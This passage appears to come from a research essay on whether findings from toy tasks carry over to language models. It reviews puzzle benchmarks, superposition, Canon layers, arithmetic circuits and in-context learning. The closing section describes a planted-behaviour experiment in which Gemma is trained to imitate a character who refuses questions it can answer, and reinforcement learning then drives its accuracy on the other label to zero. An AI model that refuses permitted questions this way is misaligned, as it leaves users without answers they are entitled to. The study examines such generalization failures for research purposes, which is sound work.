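Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models could evidently produce the algorithm, which is famous, but this doesn't show that they could carry it out step by step. Including the procedure in the prompt didn't help, perhaps because the models could already produce it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a procedure didn't help with the checkers puzzle either, which is less familiar. But that procedure was a general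 search with backtracking, which left the model to find the right moves itself.

The finding least weakened by the criticism is that these models made mistakes in carrying out a long procedure, even when they knew the procedure and it fit well within their output limits. The broader claim about reasoning is much weaker, partly because the puzzles did not remove the effects of training data. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training.

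All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The point of collapse varied among those models, so we cannot infer from these results where 2026 models would fail, or whether they would fail at all.

### A network that seemed to do too much

A fault in a toy task can also make a network look more capable than it is. Networks can store extra features in superposition, and they may also be able to compute more functions than they have neurons, which researchers call *computation in superposition*. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trained network that seemed to do this. The researchers called it a model of compressed computation and used it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms.

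The network receives 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1. For each number *x*, it should return *x* + ReLU(*x*). It works as follows:

1. A fixed random matrix, W_E, gives each input its own direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The network multiplies each direction by its input and adds up the results.
2. A layer of 50 neurons reads this sum and computes something to add to it.
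3. A *residual connection* carries the original sum past the neurons, and the network adds the neurons' contribution.
4. The network measures the total along each of the 100 directions to get its outputs.

The residual connection is meant to supply *x*, so that the neurons only have to supply ReLU(*x*). The obvious solution is for each neuron to compute one of the 100 functions and for the network to ignore the other 50. When the input to an ignored function is nonzero, the average squared error is

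½ ∫₋₁¹ ReLU(*x*)² d*x* = 1/6.

Half the functions have this error and half have none, so the average error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better when its inputs were mostly zero, so it seemed to be computing more than 50 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. (One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on the original study.) The 100 random directions are not exactly at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, their similarity is typically about 0.03, so each output picks up a little of every other active input. The whole network computes

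W_Eᵀ W_E *x* + W_out ReLU(W_in *x*),

where *x* now stands for all 100 inputs, and W_in and W_out are the weights into and out of the neurons. Write M for I − W_Eᵀ W_E, which would be zero if the directions did not overlap. For the output to equal *x* + ReLU(*x*), the neurons must supply

W_out ReLU(W_in *x*) = ReLU(*x*) + M*x*.

The neurons' target therefore included M*x*, a mixture of the other inputs that nobody had intended to put there.

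To test whether this mattered, Bhagat and colleagues trained the 50 neurons directly on ReLU(*x*) + M*x*, so that they could choose M freely. The original kind of M reproduced the original results, but with M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs.

To check whether the mixing term had only helped training find a good solution that would also work without it, they continued training a network without the term after training it with the term. The error immediately returned to the level of the obvious solution. They also varied the strength of a random M. The network's advantage was greatest when the entries of M were about 0.03, close to the typical overlap in the original network.

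When two functions share a neuron, the input to one leaks into the output of the other. With clean targets, every leak counts as a mistake. The mixing term adds small leaks to the targets, and the trained weights closely followed the entries of M, so the network's leaks had apparently come to match those in the targets. This match explains only part of why the error in the targets helps. Bhagat and colleagues constructed weights from M alone that beat 0.083, but these did not do as well as the trained network.

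The mistake affects more than this one result, because other researchers used the network as a test case. After *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested a newer decomposition method on the same network. The method's developers were at first unsure which mechanisms the output weights contained. As with modular addition, they could not tell how the network worked just from knowing what it should compute.

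Computation in superposition may still be possible in a network like this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing term, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalizes large errors much more heavily than small ones, so training favors computing every function roughly over ignoring half of them. In the trained network, each input has its own pattern of active neurons, and they argue that the network probably computes in superposition.

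### When observing gives the wrong answer

Even a generator without such faults can mislead researchers who only observe what it produces. Suppose they want to know how many examples a model needs to learn a skill. They could generate many training sets, count how often the skill occurs in each, train a model on each and plot the models' errors against the counts. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting trend can run in the wrong direction.

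One study used strings generated by *probabilistic finite automata*. Such an automaton moves at random between a fixed set of states, with a set probability for each move, and writes one symbol per move. One automaton in the study has two branches. The first writes only the letter *a*, and the second writes strings with an odd number of *b*s, which theory predicts are hard for transformers to learn. If the automaton enters the second branch less often, the training data contains fewer of these strings, but the typical string length also changes. A poor score could then be due to the lack of examples, the change in length or the difficulty of the task.

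Comparing many automata creates a similar problem. In an example with invented numbers, half the automata are easy to learn and half are hard, and the easy ones rarely produce a certain symbol. In the third row, easy automata produce 90% of the data with few occurrences of that symbol, and hard ones produce 90% of the data with many occurrences.

| | Few occurrences | Many occurrences |
|---|---|---|
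| Error on easy automata | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Error on hard automata | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average error as observed | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Average error with equal numbers of both | 0.30 | 0.18 |

More examples reduce the error on both kinds of automaton, yet the observed error doubles.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues avoid this by choosing the count themselves. From each automaton, they might draw 500 strings that contain a certain symbol exactly N times in total. Drawing random sets until one had the right count would usually take far too long, so they use a faster method:

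1. For every state, calculate the probability that the rest of the string will contain the symbol no more times, once more, twice more, and so on.
2. Divide the N occurrences among the strings at random, with the probabilities that the automaton itself would give if its total happened to be N.
3. Write each string one symbol at a time, multiplying the probability of each move by the chance that it will lead to the required count.

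Suppose a string must contain the symbol exactly once more, and the automaton has two possible moves, neither of which writes it. The first has a probability of 0.8 and leaves a 10% chance of exactly one more occurrence. The second has a probability of 0.2 and leaves a 60% chance. The products are 0.08 and 0.12, so the sampler takes the first move 40% of the time and the second 60%. This method can make every automaton produce any feasible count, so low counts no longer come mostly from the easy automata.

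The researchers compared the two approaches on random automata with 50 states and ten symbols. They measured error as the gap between the model's predictions for the chosen symbol and the automaton's true probabilities. When they only observed how often the symbol occurred, the error rose until about 250 occurrences and then fell. When they set the number of occurrences, the error fell from the start. Automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn, so someone who only observed the counts could have wrongly concluded that the first few hundred examples made the model worse.

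The intervention also helped with the two-branch automaton. As the number of examples grew, the transformer's error on the odd-*b* task levelled off, while the error of an LSTM, an older kind of network, fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that transformers do poorly on this task.

Raising the number of visits to one branch also changes other properties of the data. If the number of strings is fixed, there must be fewer strings from the other branch, longer strings, or both. The method separates the effect of the count from the choice of automaton, but not from these other changes.

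### Checking the generator

Before giving a puzzle to a model, researchers can have a program search for a solution, which takes almost no time for River Crossing. If we count only how many actors and agents are on each bank and where the boat is, six pairs have 38 safe positions. By Efimova's count, the travellers can reach only 17 of these in a boat for three, and the finish is not one of them, so the puzzle has no solution. Spahn and Zeilberger (2022), in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, give a quick way to count the shortest solutions without listing them, and this count might be a better measure of difficulty than the number of pairs. When a full search would take too long, a generator can sometimes start from the solved position and work backwards through legal moves, so that every puzzle has a solution.

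A trivial baseline shows how well a model can do without the ability researchers want to measure. For example, a short script could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. But the baseline must be calculated for the same task the model is given. The 0.083 baseline for compressed computation assumed clean targets, while the network had mixed ones. Even with clean targets, a network could beat 0.083 when many inputs were nonzero by adding a rough average to the outputs it otherwise ignored. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore recommends checking the mechanism as well as the loss.

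Researchers should also check that the instructions, targets and scoring describe the same task. Lawsen quotes a prompt for the blocks puzzle that included an instruction to find the shortest solution, although the scoring program accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions would have attempted a much harder problem than the one it was scored on. The prompt in the revised Apple paper no longer includes that instruction. For a trained network, researchers can usefully write out the full equation for the output, as Bhagat and colleagues did, and remove any term the task does not need.

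Researchers can also check whether the generator varies only one factor at a time. In the Apple experiments, the boat grew from two seats to three when the number of pairs rose from three to four, so a drop in accuracy could have come from either change. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept the boat at four seats while varying the number of pairs, and found that adding pairs did not consistently lower Gemini's success rate. For training data, researchers can set the number of examples directly, then repeat the experiment with strings of equal length to check whether length explains the result.

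## Do toy results carry over to language models?

Even a well-designed toy task can produce results that don't hold for language models. To find out whether they hold, researchers have to repeat the test on larger models or natural data. When they have done so, the direction of an effect has carried over more often than its size or the mechanism behind it.

### Canon layers

Architectures are hard to compare on natural text because the differences between them are often smaller than the noise. When Allen-Zhu pretrained his 1.3-billion-parameter models, changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 points on one standard test and 9 on another, so a 2-point gain from a new architecture could easily be due to chance.

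He therefore also trained small models on five synthetic tasks, one for each ability he wanted to measure:

- **Depo (reasoning depth):** The model reads a shuffled list of links, such as "B follows A", and must name the item several steps after a given one.
- **Brevo (reasoning breadth):** The model reads which items depend on which, and must list everything that one item depends on, directly or indirectly.
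- **Capo (knowledge capacity):** The model learns invented biographies, and the score is the amount of information it stores per parameter.
- **Mano (knowledge manipulation):** This is the modular-arithmetic task that Wang and colleagues borrowed for their study of scaling laws.
- **Lano (language structure):** The model learns to write strings that follow a nested grammar, in which the role of one symbol can depend on the whole string.

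Most of the architectures he tested improved on these tasks when he added what he calls Canon layers. A Canon layer mixes the model's activity at each token with its activity at the three tokens before:

*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ + *w*₀ ⊙ *h*ₜ + *w*₁ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₃

Here *h*ₜ is the activity at token *t*, the *w*s are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In a standard transformer, these layers added about 0.5% more parameters. They increased reasoning depth two- to fourfold, reasoning breadth by 30% and knowledge capacity by 10–15%.

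The direct benefit of a Canon layer is much smaller than that. Suppose a text contains "Ada 1815" and the model must later recall Ada's year. A transformer normally needs one attention layer to attach the name to the year and another to look up the year by the name. A Canon layer can do the first step, which saves at most one attention layer. Allen-Zhu attributes the rest of the gain to faster learning. A model learns one-step problems before two-step problems, and he argues that Canon layers make it easier to adjust the early steps while the model is learning the later ones. He expects an ordinary transformer to catch up if trained for long enough.

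In a harder version of Depo, each link took up 10 to 14 tokens, far more than the four that a Canon layer covers. The standard transformer failed completely, while the one with Canon layers reached high accuracy even at sixteen steps. This is evidence against the suspicion that Depo favours Canon layers because it puts the two ends of each link side by side.

The test on natural text uses 1.3-billion-parameter models. Three of the architectures below (GLA, Mamba2 and GDN) are "linear" models, which compress the preceding text into a fixed amount of memory instead of attending to every earlier token.

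| Change or comparison | Synthetic tasks | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Add Canon layers to a transformer that has no position information | Rises from near zero to about the level of a standard transformer with Canon layers | Rises to the level of a standard transformer |
| Add Canon layers to GLA | Reasoning depth rises from one step to four, and GLA matches or beats Mamba2 | GLA beats Mamba2 and matches GDN |
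| Remove Mamba2's built-in mixing of neighbouring tokens | Falls to the level of GLA | Falls to the level of GLA |
| Remove the same part from GDN | Ruins performance on Mano and Lano | Hardly any effect |
| Add Canon layers to a standard transformer | Reasoning depth rises two to four times | No clear difference |
| Compare transformers with linear models, all with Canon layers | Transformers reason two to four times as deeply | Transformers retrieve facts better, but every model fails at two-step reasoning |

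The toy predicted several of these results well. The exception that matters most to developers is that the standard transformer did not show the toy's largest benefit on natural text. However, the natural-text experiment could hardly have detected that benefit, because every model scored between 30% and 36% on the two-step questions about birth years, and guessing among the three years would give 33%.

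Allen-Zhu reports that transformers with Canon layers clearly outperform those without in larger runs of 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. If this holds up, the toy results will have predicted a difference that ordinary academic experiments are too small to reveal. But the larger results are preliminary, and Allen-Zhu invented the layers. The comparisons also give every architecture the same number of training steps, which doesn't account for differences in speed. A simple implementation of Canon layers made a 1.3-billion-parameter model 12–21% slower.

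### Addition in large models

Research on modular addition in small networks predicted that if language models add in the same way, they would represent numbers as points on circles and add them by adding angles.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers below 100. They found that nine quantities described a number *a* well. One is *a* itself, and the other eight are

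cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

For each T, *a* goes around a circle once every T steps. Together with the straight line for *a*, these circles form a kind of helix.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with a wrong first number, then replaced the activity at that number with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21. Restoring the full original activity raised it by 8.34, and restoring only its nine main dimensions, without assuming any circles, raised it by 6.13. As a negative control, they also fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, and it had no such effect.

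The circles carried over from the small networks, with some differences. The language models also represent the size of a number along a line, and their circles reflect the decimal system. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the components of GPT-J that turn the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*, but they could not isolate how those components do it. They suspect the components use the same trigonometric identities as the small networks. The helix for the answer had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

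Months are a better test of the toy prediction, because adding months is modular. To find the month six months after August, a network that had learned only this task might rotate halfway around a circle of twelve months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B instead treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February.

They showed this by copying activity from the middle of the model between prompts. When they copied it from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, Llama tended to output 14 or 114. Across all the month questions, it output the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month. Its outputs also differed for sums of 9 and 21, though both correspond to September. Even for questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October,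 the copied activity produced the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases, so the mistake in those cases must come after the addition.

The strange answer of 114 makes sense if we work out where the numbers lie on the circles. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, explains that the model computes the sum separately on each circle. For 14, the remainder is 0 on the circle of period 2 and 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. The researchers also found circles of periods 20, 50 and 100. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 lie at the same point on every circle, and the model needs some other information to tell them apart.

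The evidence that Llama uses these circles is good but incomplete. Feucht and colleagues could make Llama answer with a month of their choice by moving its activity around the circles, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold to do so.

The small networks were therefore a good guide to how Llama represents numbers, but not to how it adds months. They learned only one task, which had the modulus built in. Llama must also do ordinary addition, which it can reuse for months, weekdays and hours. It is surprisingly bad at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

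*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, seems at first to contradict the circles. A blog review of the paper describes Haiku's method of addition as a set of learned shortcuts that resemble lookup tables. For example, one feature becomes active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

The two accounts overlap, because a circle of period 10 gives the same last digit. They differ in whether one mechanism handles every pair of digits or each pair has its own entry. Researchers could test this by switching off the feature for 6 and 9 and checking whether the model can still add 7 and 8.

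The accounts may also differ because of the tools used. Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of Haiku with a transcoder that has 30 million sparse features, which might split one continuous circle into many separate features. They treat their findings from this replacement as hypotheses to test by intervening on Haiku itself. They report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

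### In-context learning as gradient descent

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. One explanation, drawn from small transformers, is that the model performs gradient descent inside its layers.

The toy domain is linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) that follow a hidden rule *y* = *w* · *x*, with a new *w* for each prompt, and the model must predict *y* for a new *x*. Consider a learner that starts from *w* = 0 and takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the sum of the squared errors. It arrives at

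*w* = η Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

and therefore predicts

*ŷ* = η Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*).

A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new *x* with each *x*ᵢ and adds up the *y*ᵢ, each weighted by how well its *x*ᵢ matches. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the first step gives *w* = 1, so the prediction for *x* = 3 is 3. A second layer can take another step, which gives *w* = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5. More layers would bring the prediction closer to the right answer, 6.

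A transformer that can carry out an algorithm won't necessarily learn it. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) examines whether transformers learn such algorithms, and cites several experiments in which transformers trained on random regression problems seemed to learn gradient descent.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen et al., 2023) challenges the idea that pretrained language models do the same. There is good reason to doubt it, because the small transformers were trained only on regression prompts and so had to learn to fit a new function from examples. A language model is trained to predict text, and in-context learning comes as a by-product.

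Many real prompts also don't require learning a new function. Given three English words with their French translations, a model that already knows French only has to recognise that the task is translation. For other prompts, the model may only need to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, which induction heads can do. The regression toy rules out task recognition and gives little use for pattern continuation, so we can't use it to determine which of these a language model relies on.

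The formula suggests testing whether reordering the examples changes a language model's answer. The sum is the same in any order, so if the answer changes, the model isn't simply taking one gradient descent step on all the examples together. It might still be learning from them one at a time, in which case the order would matter. Researchers therefore need to say which version of gradient descent they mean before they run the test.

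### Explanations that hold only on familiar data

Researchers often explain a network by simplifying it and studying the simpler version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the simpler version still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with twenty types of bracket nested up to ten deep. After "( [", for example, the network must close the square bracket before the round one. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, either by keeping only the most important dimensions or by replacing each vector with the centre of a cluster of similar ones. In a third simplification, they made the layer attend to a single token.

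The simplified network, reduced to only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so anyone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated the original.

Attending to a single token caused the opposite error. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original network got about 75% of the brackets right, and the simplified one did slightly better.

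Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with at most three levels of nesting, then tested them on more deeply nested Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models again matched the originals less well on unfamiliar code. The mismatch was larger for predictions that depend on using one piece of information precisely, such as matching a bracket, and smaller where several nearby clues help.

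The warning from the toy domain therefore carried over to language models, though more strongly for some types of prediction than others. It may also apply to the helix. The main direction in which GPT-J represents numbers changes abruptly at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their account of addition only on smaller numbers.

### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

Some researchers have drawn much broader conclusions from how toy models behave on unfamiliar data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy. A puzzle of this kind might ask the model to move each letter of CAT one place along the alphabet, giving DBU, and then reverse the result, giving UBD. The model writes out the steps before its answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

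The researchers then tested the models on questions whose tasks, lengths or format differed from those in the training data, and the models' reasoning failed. They concluded that models imitate the chains of reasoning in their training data, and that their apparent ability to reason is "a brittle mirage" outside that data.

The result is believable for the small models, but it is much less clear whether it applies to large ones. Training on only a handful of letter rules puts little pressure on a model to learn a general way of combining rules, just as the modular-addition networks didn't need to learn ordinary addition. Natural text, however, contains an enormous variety of tasks, and a general method might be the easiest way to handle them all.

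Researchers can also easily identify what lies outside a toy model's training data, which is very hard to do for a language model. If a large model solves an unusual problem, a defender of the mirage claim can reply that something similar must have been in its training data. No success could refute the claim unless researchers specify in advance which problems count as unfamiliar.

In another toy study, reinforcement learning helped Zhang and colleagues' small models with harder problems, so brittleness may depend on how a model was trained as well as on how far a question is from the training data.

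A test of the mirage claim on a large model could use two newly invented letter rules. Suppose the model applies each rule correctly 90% of the time when a problem needs only that rule. If it can combine them, and its errors are independent, it should solve about 81% of the problems that need both. A score far below that, such as 20%, would support the claim, and a score of 80% would count against it.

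### When learning a task doesn't help with code

Researchers also train models on synthetic tasks in the hope of improving more useful abilities. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, 2026) shows that more training on such a task can improve a model's performance on it while adding little on other tasks.

In each of his main runs, 70% of the pretraining data was ordinary Python code. The other 30% was a mixture of three sources, and only this mixture changed:

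- OpenCodeInstruct, a large set of programming instructions with solutions
- a curated suite of 12 synthetic tasks related to code, such as executing a procedure or keeping track of changing values
- 15 tasks based on standard probes from the research literature, such as copying a sequence or matching brackets.

For each synthetic task, Rubin compared nine runs that contained different amounts of it. He measured how far the model's loss on the task fell during a run, written Δ, and fitted

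Δ = *a* + *b* log₂ *e*,

where *e* is the number of tokens of that task in the run. The slope *b* is the extra learning from each doubling. To see whether a slope could be due to chance, he shuffled the amounts among the nine runs 2,000 times and fitted it again.

By this test, the model learned 14 of the 27 tasks better when it saw more of them: ten of the 12 curated tasks but only four of the 15 based on the literature. With 27 tasks and a 5% threshold, one or two could pass by luck, and correcting for this reduced the 14 to eight. The comparison is a little unfair to the literature tasks, because more practice shouldn't help much with two of them, one with a constant answer and one with random answers.

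If learning predicted usefulness well, the curated suite should have been excellent training data. Rubin fine-tuned every model the same way, then tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A model's score is the share of problems it solved at least once in twenty attempts.

| Contents of the 30% mixture | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| Curated tasks only | 15.9% |
| 75% curated, 25% OpenCodeInstruct | 18.9% |
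| Half of each | 20.7% |
| 25% curated, 75% OpenCodeInstruct | 22.6% |
| OpenCodeInstruct only | 19.5% |

A run with ordinary Python alone scored 16.5%. The curated tasks were therefore useless by themselves but perhaps helpful in small amounts.

The details are less certain than the general pattern. The gap between 22.6% and 19.5% is only five problems, and the gap between 15.9% and 16.5% is only one, so these results don't show that training only on curated tasks does harm. The fine-tuning also used the same OpenCodeInstruct examples as the pretraining, which may have favoured models that had already seen them.

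Stronger evidence comes from an automatic scheduler that gave more training time to the tasks whose loss it predicted would fall most. In all three main runs where its choices were unconstrained, it cut OpenCodeInstruct to less than 5% of the mixture within 5,000 steps. The resulting models scored 2.4 to 11.0 points lower on HumanEval than comparable models trained on fixed mixtures. Rubin recommends choosing the mixture by its effect on the ability developers care about.

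### Looking for the cause of a failed prediction

When a toy result doesn't carry over, the cause is often one of the following, and researchers can test for each of them.

| Possible cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption built into the toy | Regression prompts force a network to fit a new function | Include prompts whose task the network has already learned |
| Missing competing tasks | Modular-addition networks never needed ordinary addition | Train the same network on both |
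| Scale | No 1.3-billion-parameter model could do two-step reasoning, with or without Canon layers | Train larger models until at least one can do the task |
| Different data | Simplified bracket networks matched the originals only on familiar patterns | Change one property of the test data at a time |

The experiment on competing tasks would need only small networks. One group could learn only addition modulo 12, while another also learned ordinary addition. If the second group began to add modulo 12 by first computing the decimal sum, as Llama does with months, the lack of ordinary addition in the original toy task would be enough to explain the failed prediction. If it didn't, scale or the variety of natural text would become more likely explanations.

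### Testing in stages

Instead of going straight from a toy to a language model, researchers can take several smaller steps:

1. **Toy domain.** Test the method on a task with known rules and right answers.
2. **Semi-synthetic model.** Test it on a network trained to implement a known algorithm, as in InterpBench.
3. **Planted behaviour.** Train a real language model to behave in a known way, and test the method on that.
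4. **Natural behaviour.** Test the method on something that the language model learned without any such help.

Each stage is more realistic than the one before but provides less ground truth. By the fourth, researchers may have only the model's later behaviour to compare with their predictions. However, neighbouring stages differ in fewer ways than the first and last do. If a method passes the second stage and fails the third, researchers can look for the cause in what changed between them, such as the model's size or its natural pretraining. This reduces the problem of the extrapolator's circle but doesn't remove it.

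Before each stage, researchers should write down what they expect, how large the effect should be and which result would count as a failure. Otherwise, they can easily find some resemblance between a toy and a language model afterwards. SynthSAEBench, for example, reproduces patterns that its developers already knew about. Lindsey and colleagues followed the better practice on a small scale by settling on labels for Haiku's features before measuring the effects of altering those features.

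### Alice and Bob

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) offer a good example of the third stage. They wanted a language model to get better at the questions in its training and worse at identical questions elsewhere.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Both begin by giving their names, so the researchers can see which one the model is imitating. After 1,500 fine-tuning examples, the model chose each character about half the time.

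The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, and rewarded only correct answers. They expected this to make the model choose Alice, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose the model picks character *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, and the character earns an average reward *r*ᵢ. If training can change only these probabilities, it pushes the score that determines *w*ᵢ at the rate

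*w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*),

where *R* is the average reward over all the characters. If Alice earns 0.6 on these questions and Bob earns nothing, *R* starts at 0.3. The push is then +0.15 for Alice and −0.15 for Bob, and it continues until the model almost always chooses Alice.

The model behaved as predicted. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model imitated Bob and stopped answering questions labelled A. The original Gemma had scored 65.1%, so the model could still answer the questions but had learned to imitate someone who refuses half of them.

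Larger and different models, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, gave the same result. It also held when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. They then expanded the design to twenty characters, each answering three of six labels. Training on three labels selected the one character who answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero.

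Another version used years as labels. Each character answered questions only up to 2024, 2025 or 2026, and the model at first mostly imitated the one who stopped at 2024. Training on questions from 2025 shifted it to the next character, and training on questions from 2026 shifted it to the last, but its accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues use this to illustrate how developers could keep retraining a model on recent tasks and still have it fail unexpectedly on the next ones. However, the setup largely guaranteed the result for 2027, since none of the characters answered questions from that year.

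The experiment with Alice and Bob has a similar limitation. A natural language model might also contain a third character, Carol, who answers everything. Carol would earn the same reward as Alice on questions labelled A, so the reward couldn't separate them. The formula above would give the larger push to whichever of them the model already chose more often. If the model started with probabilities of 0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 for Carol, the push would be 0.108 for Alice and 0.018 for Carol, and training would still favour Alice, who refuses B. If Alice's and Carol's starting probabilities were swapped, training would favour Carol, who is helpful everywhere.

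The planted model is still useful for testing methods of predicting how training will change a model. Given the model from before reinforcement learning and the label that training will use, a researcher could use such a method to predict the model's accuracy on the other label after training. Adding Carol at different starting probabilities would make the test harder, because the correct answer would no longer always be zero.

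The fourth stage would require the same kind of prediction for a model with no planted characters. Barzdukas and colleagues have relaxed some of their design's artificial features one at a time, for example by identifying characters by the language they reason in instead of by name, but found it difficult to relax them all together. A natural model's output won't name the character it is imitating, and the model may not have distinct characters. Researchers would first need a way to recognise the model's possible behaviours and to estimate how likely each one is before training begins.
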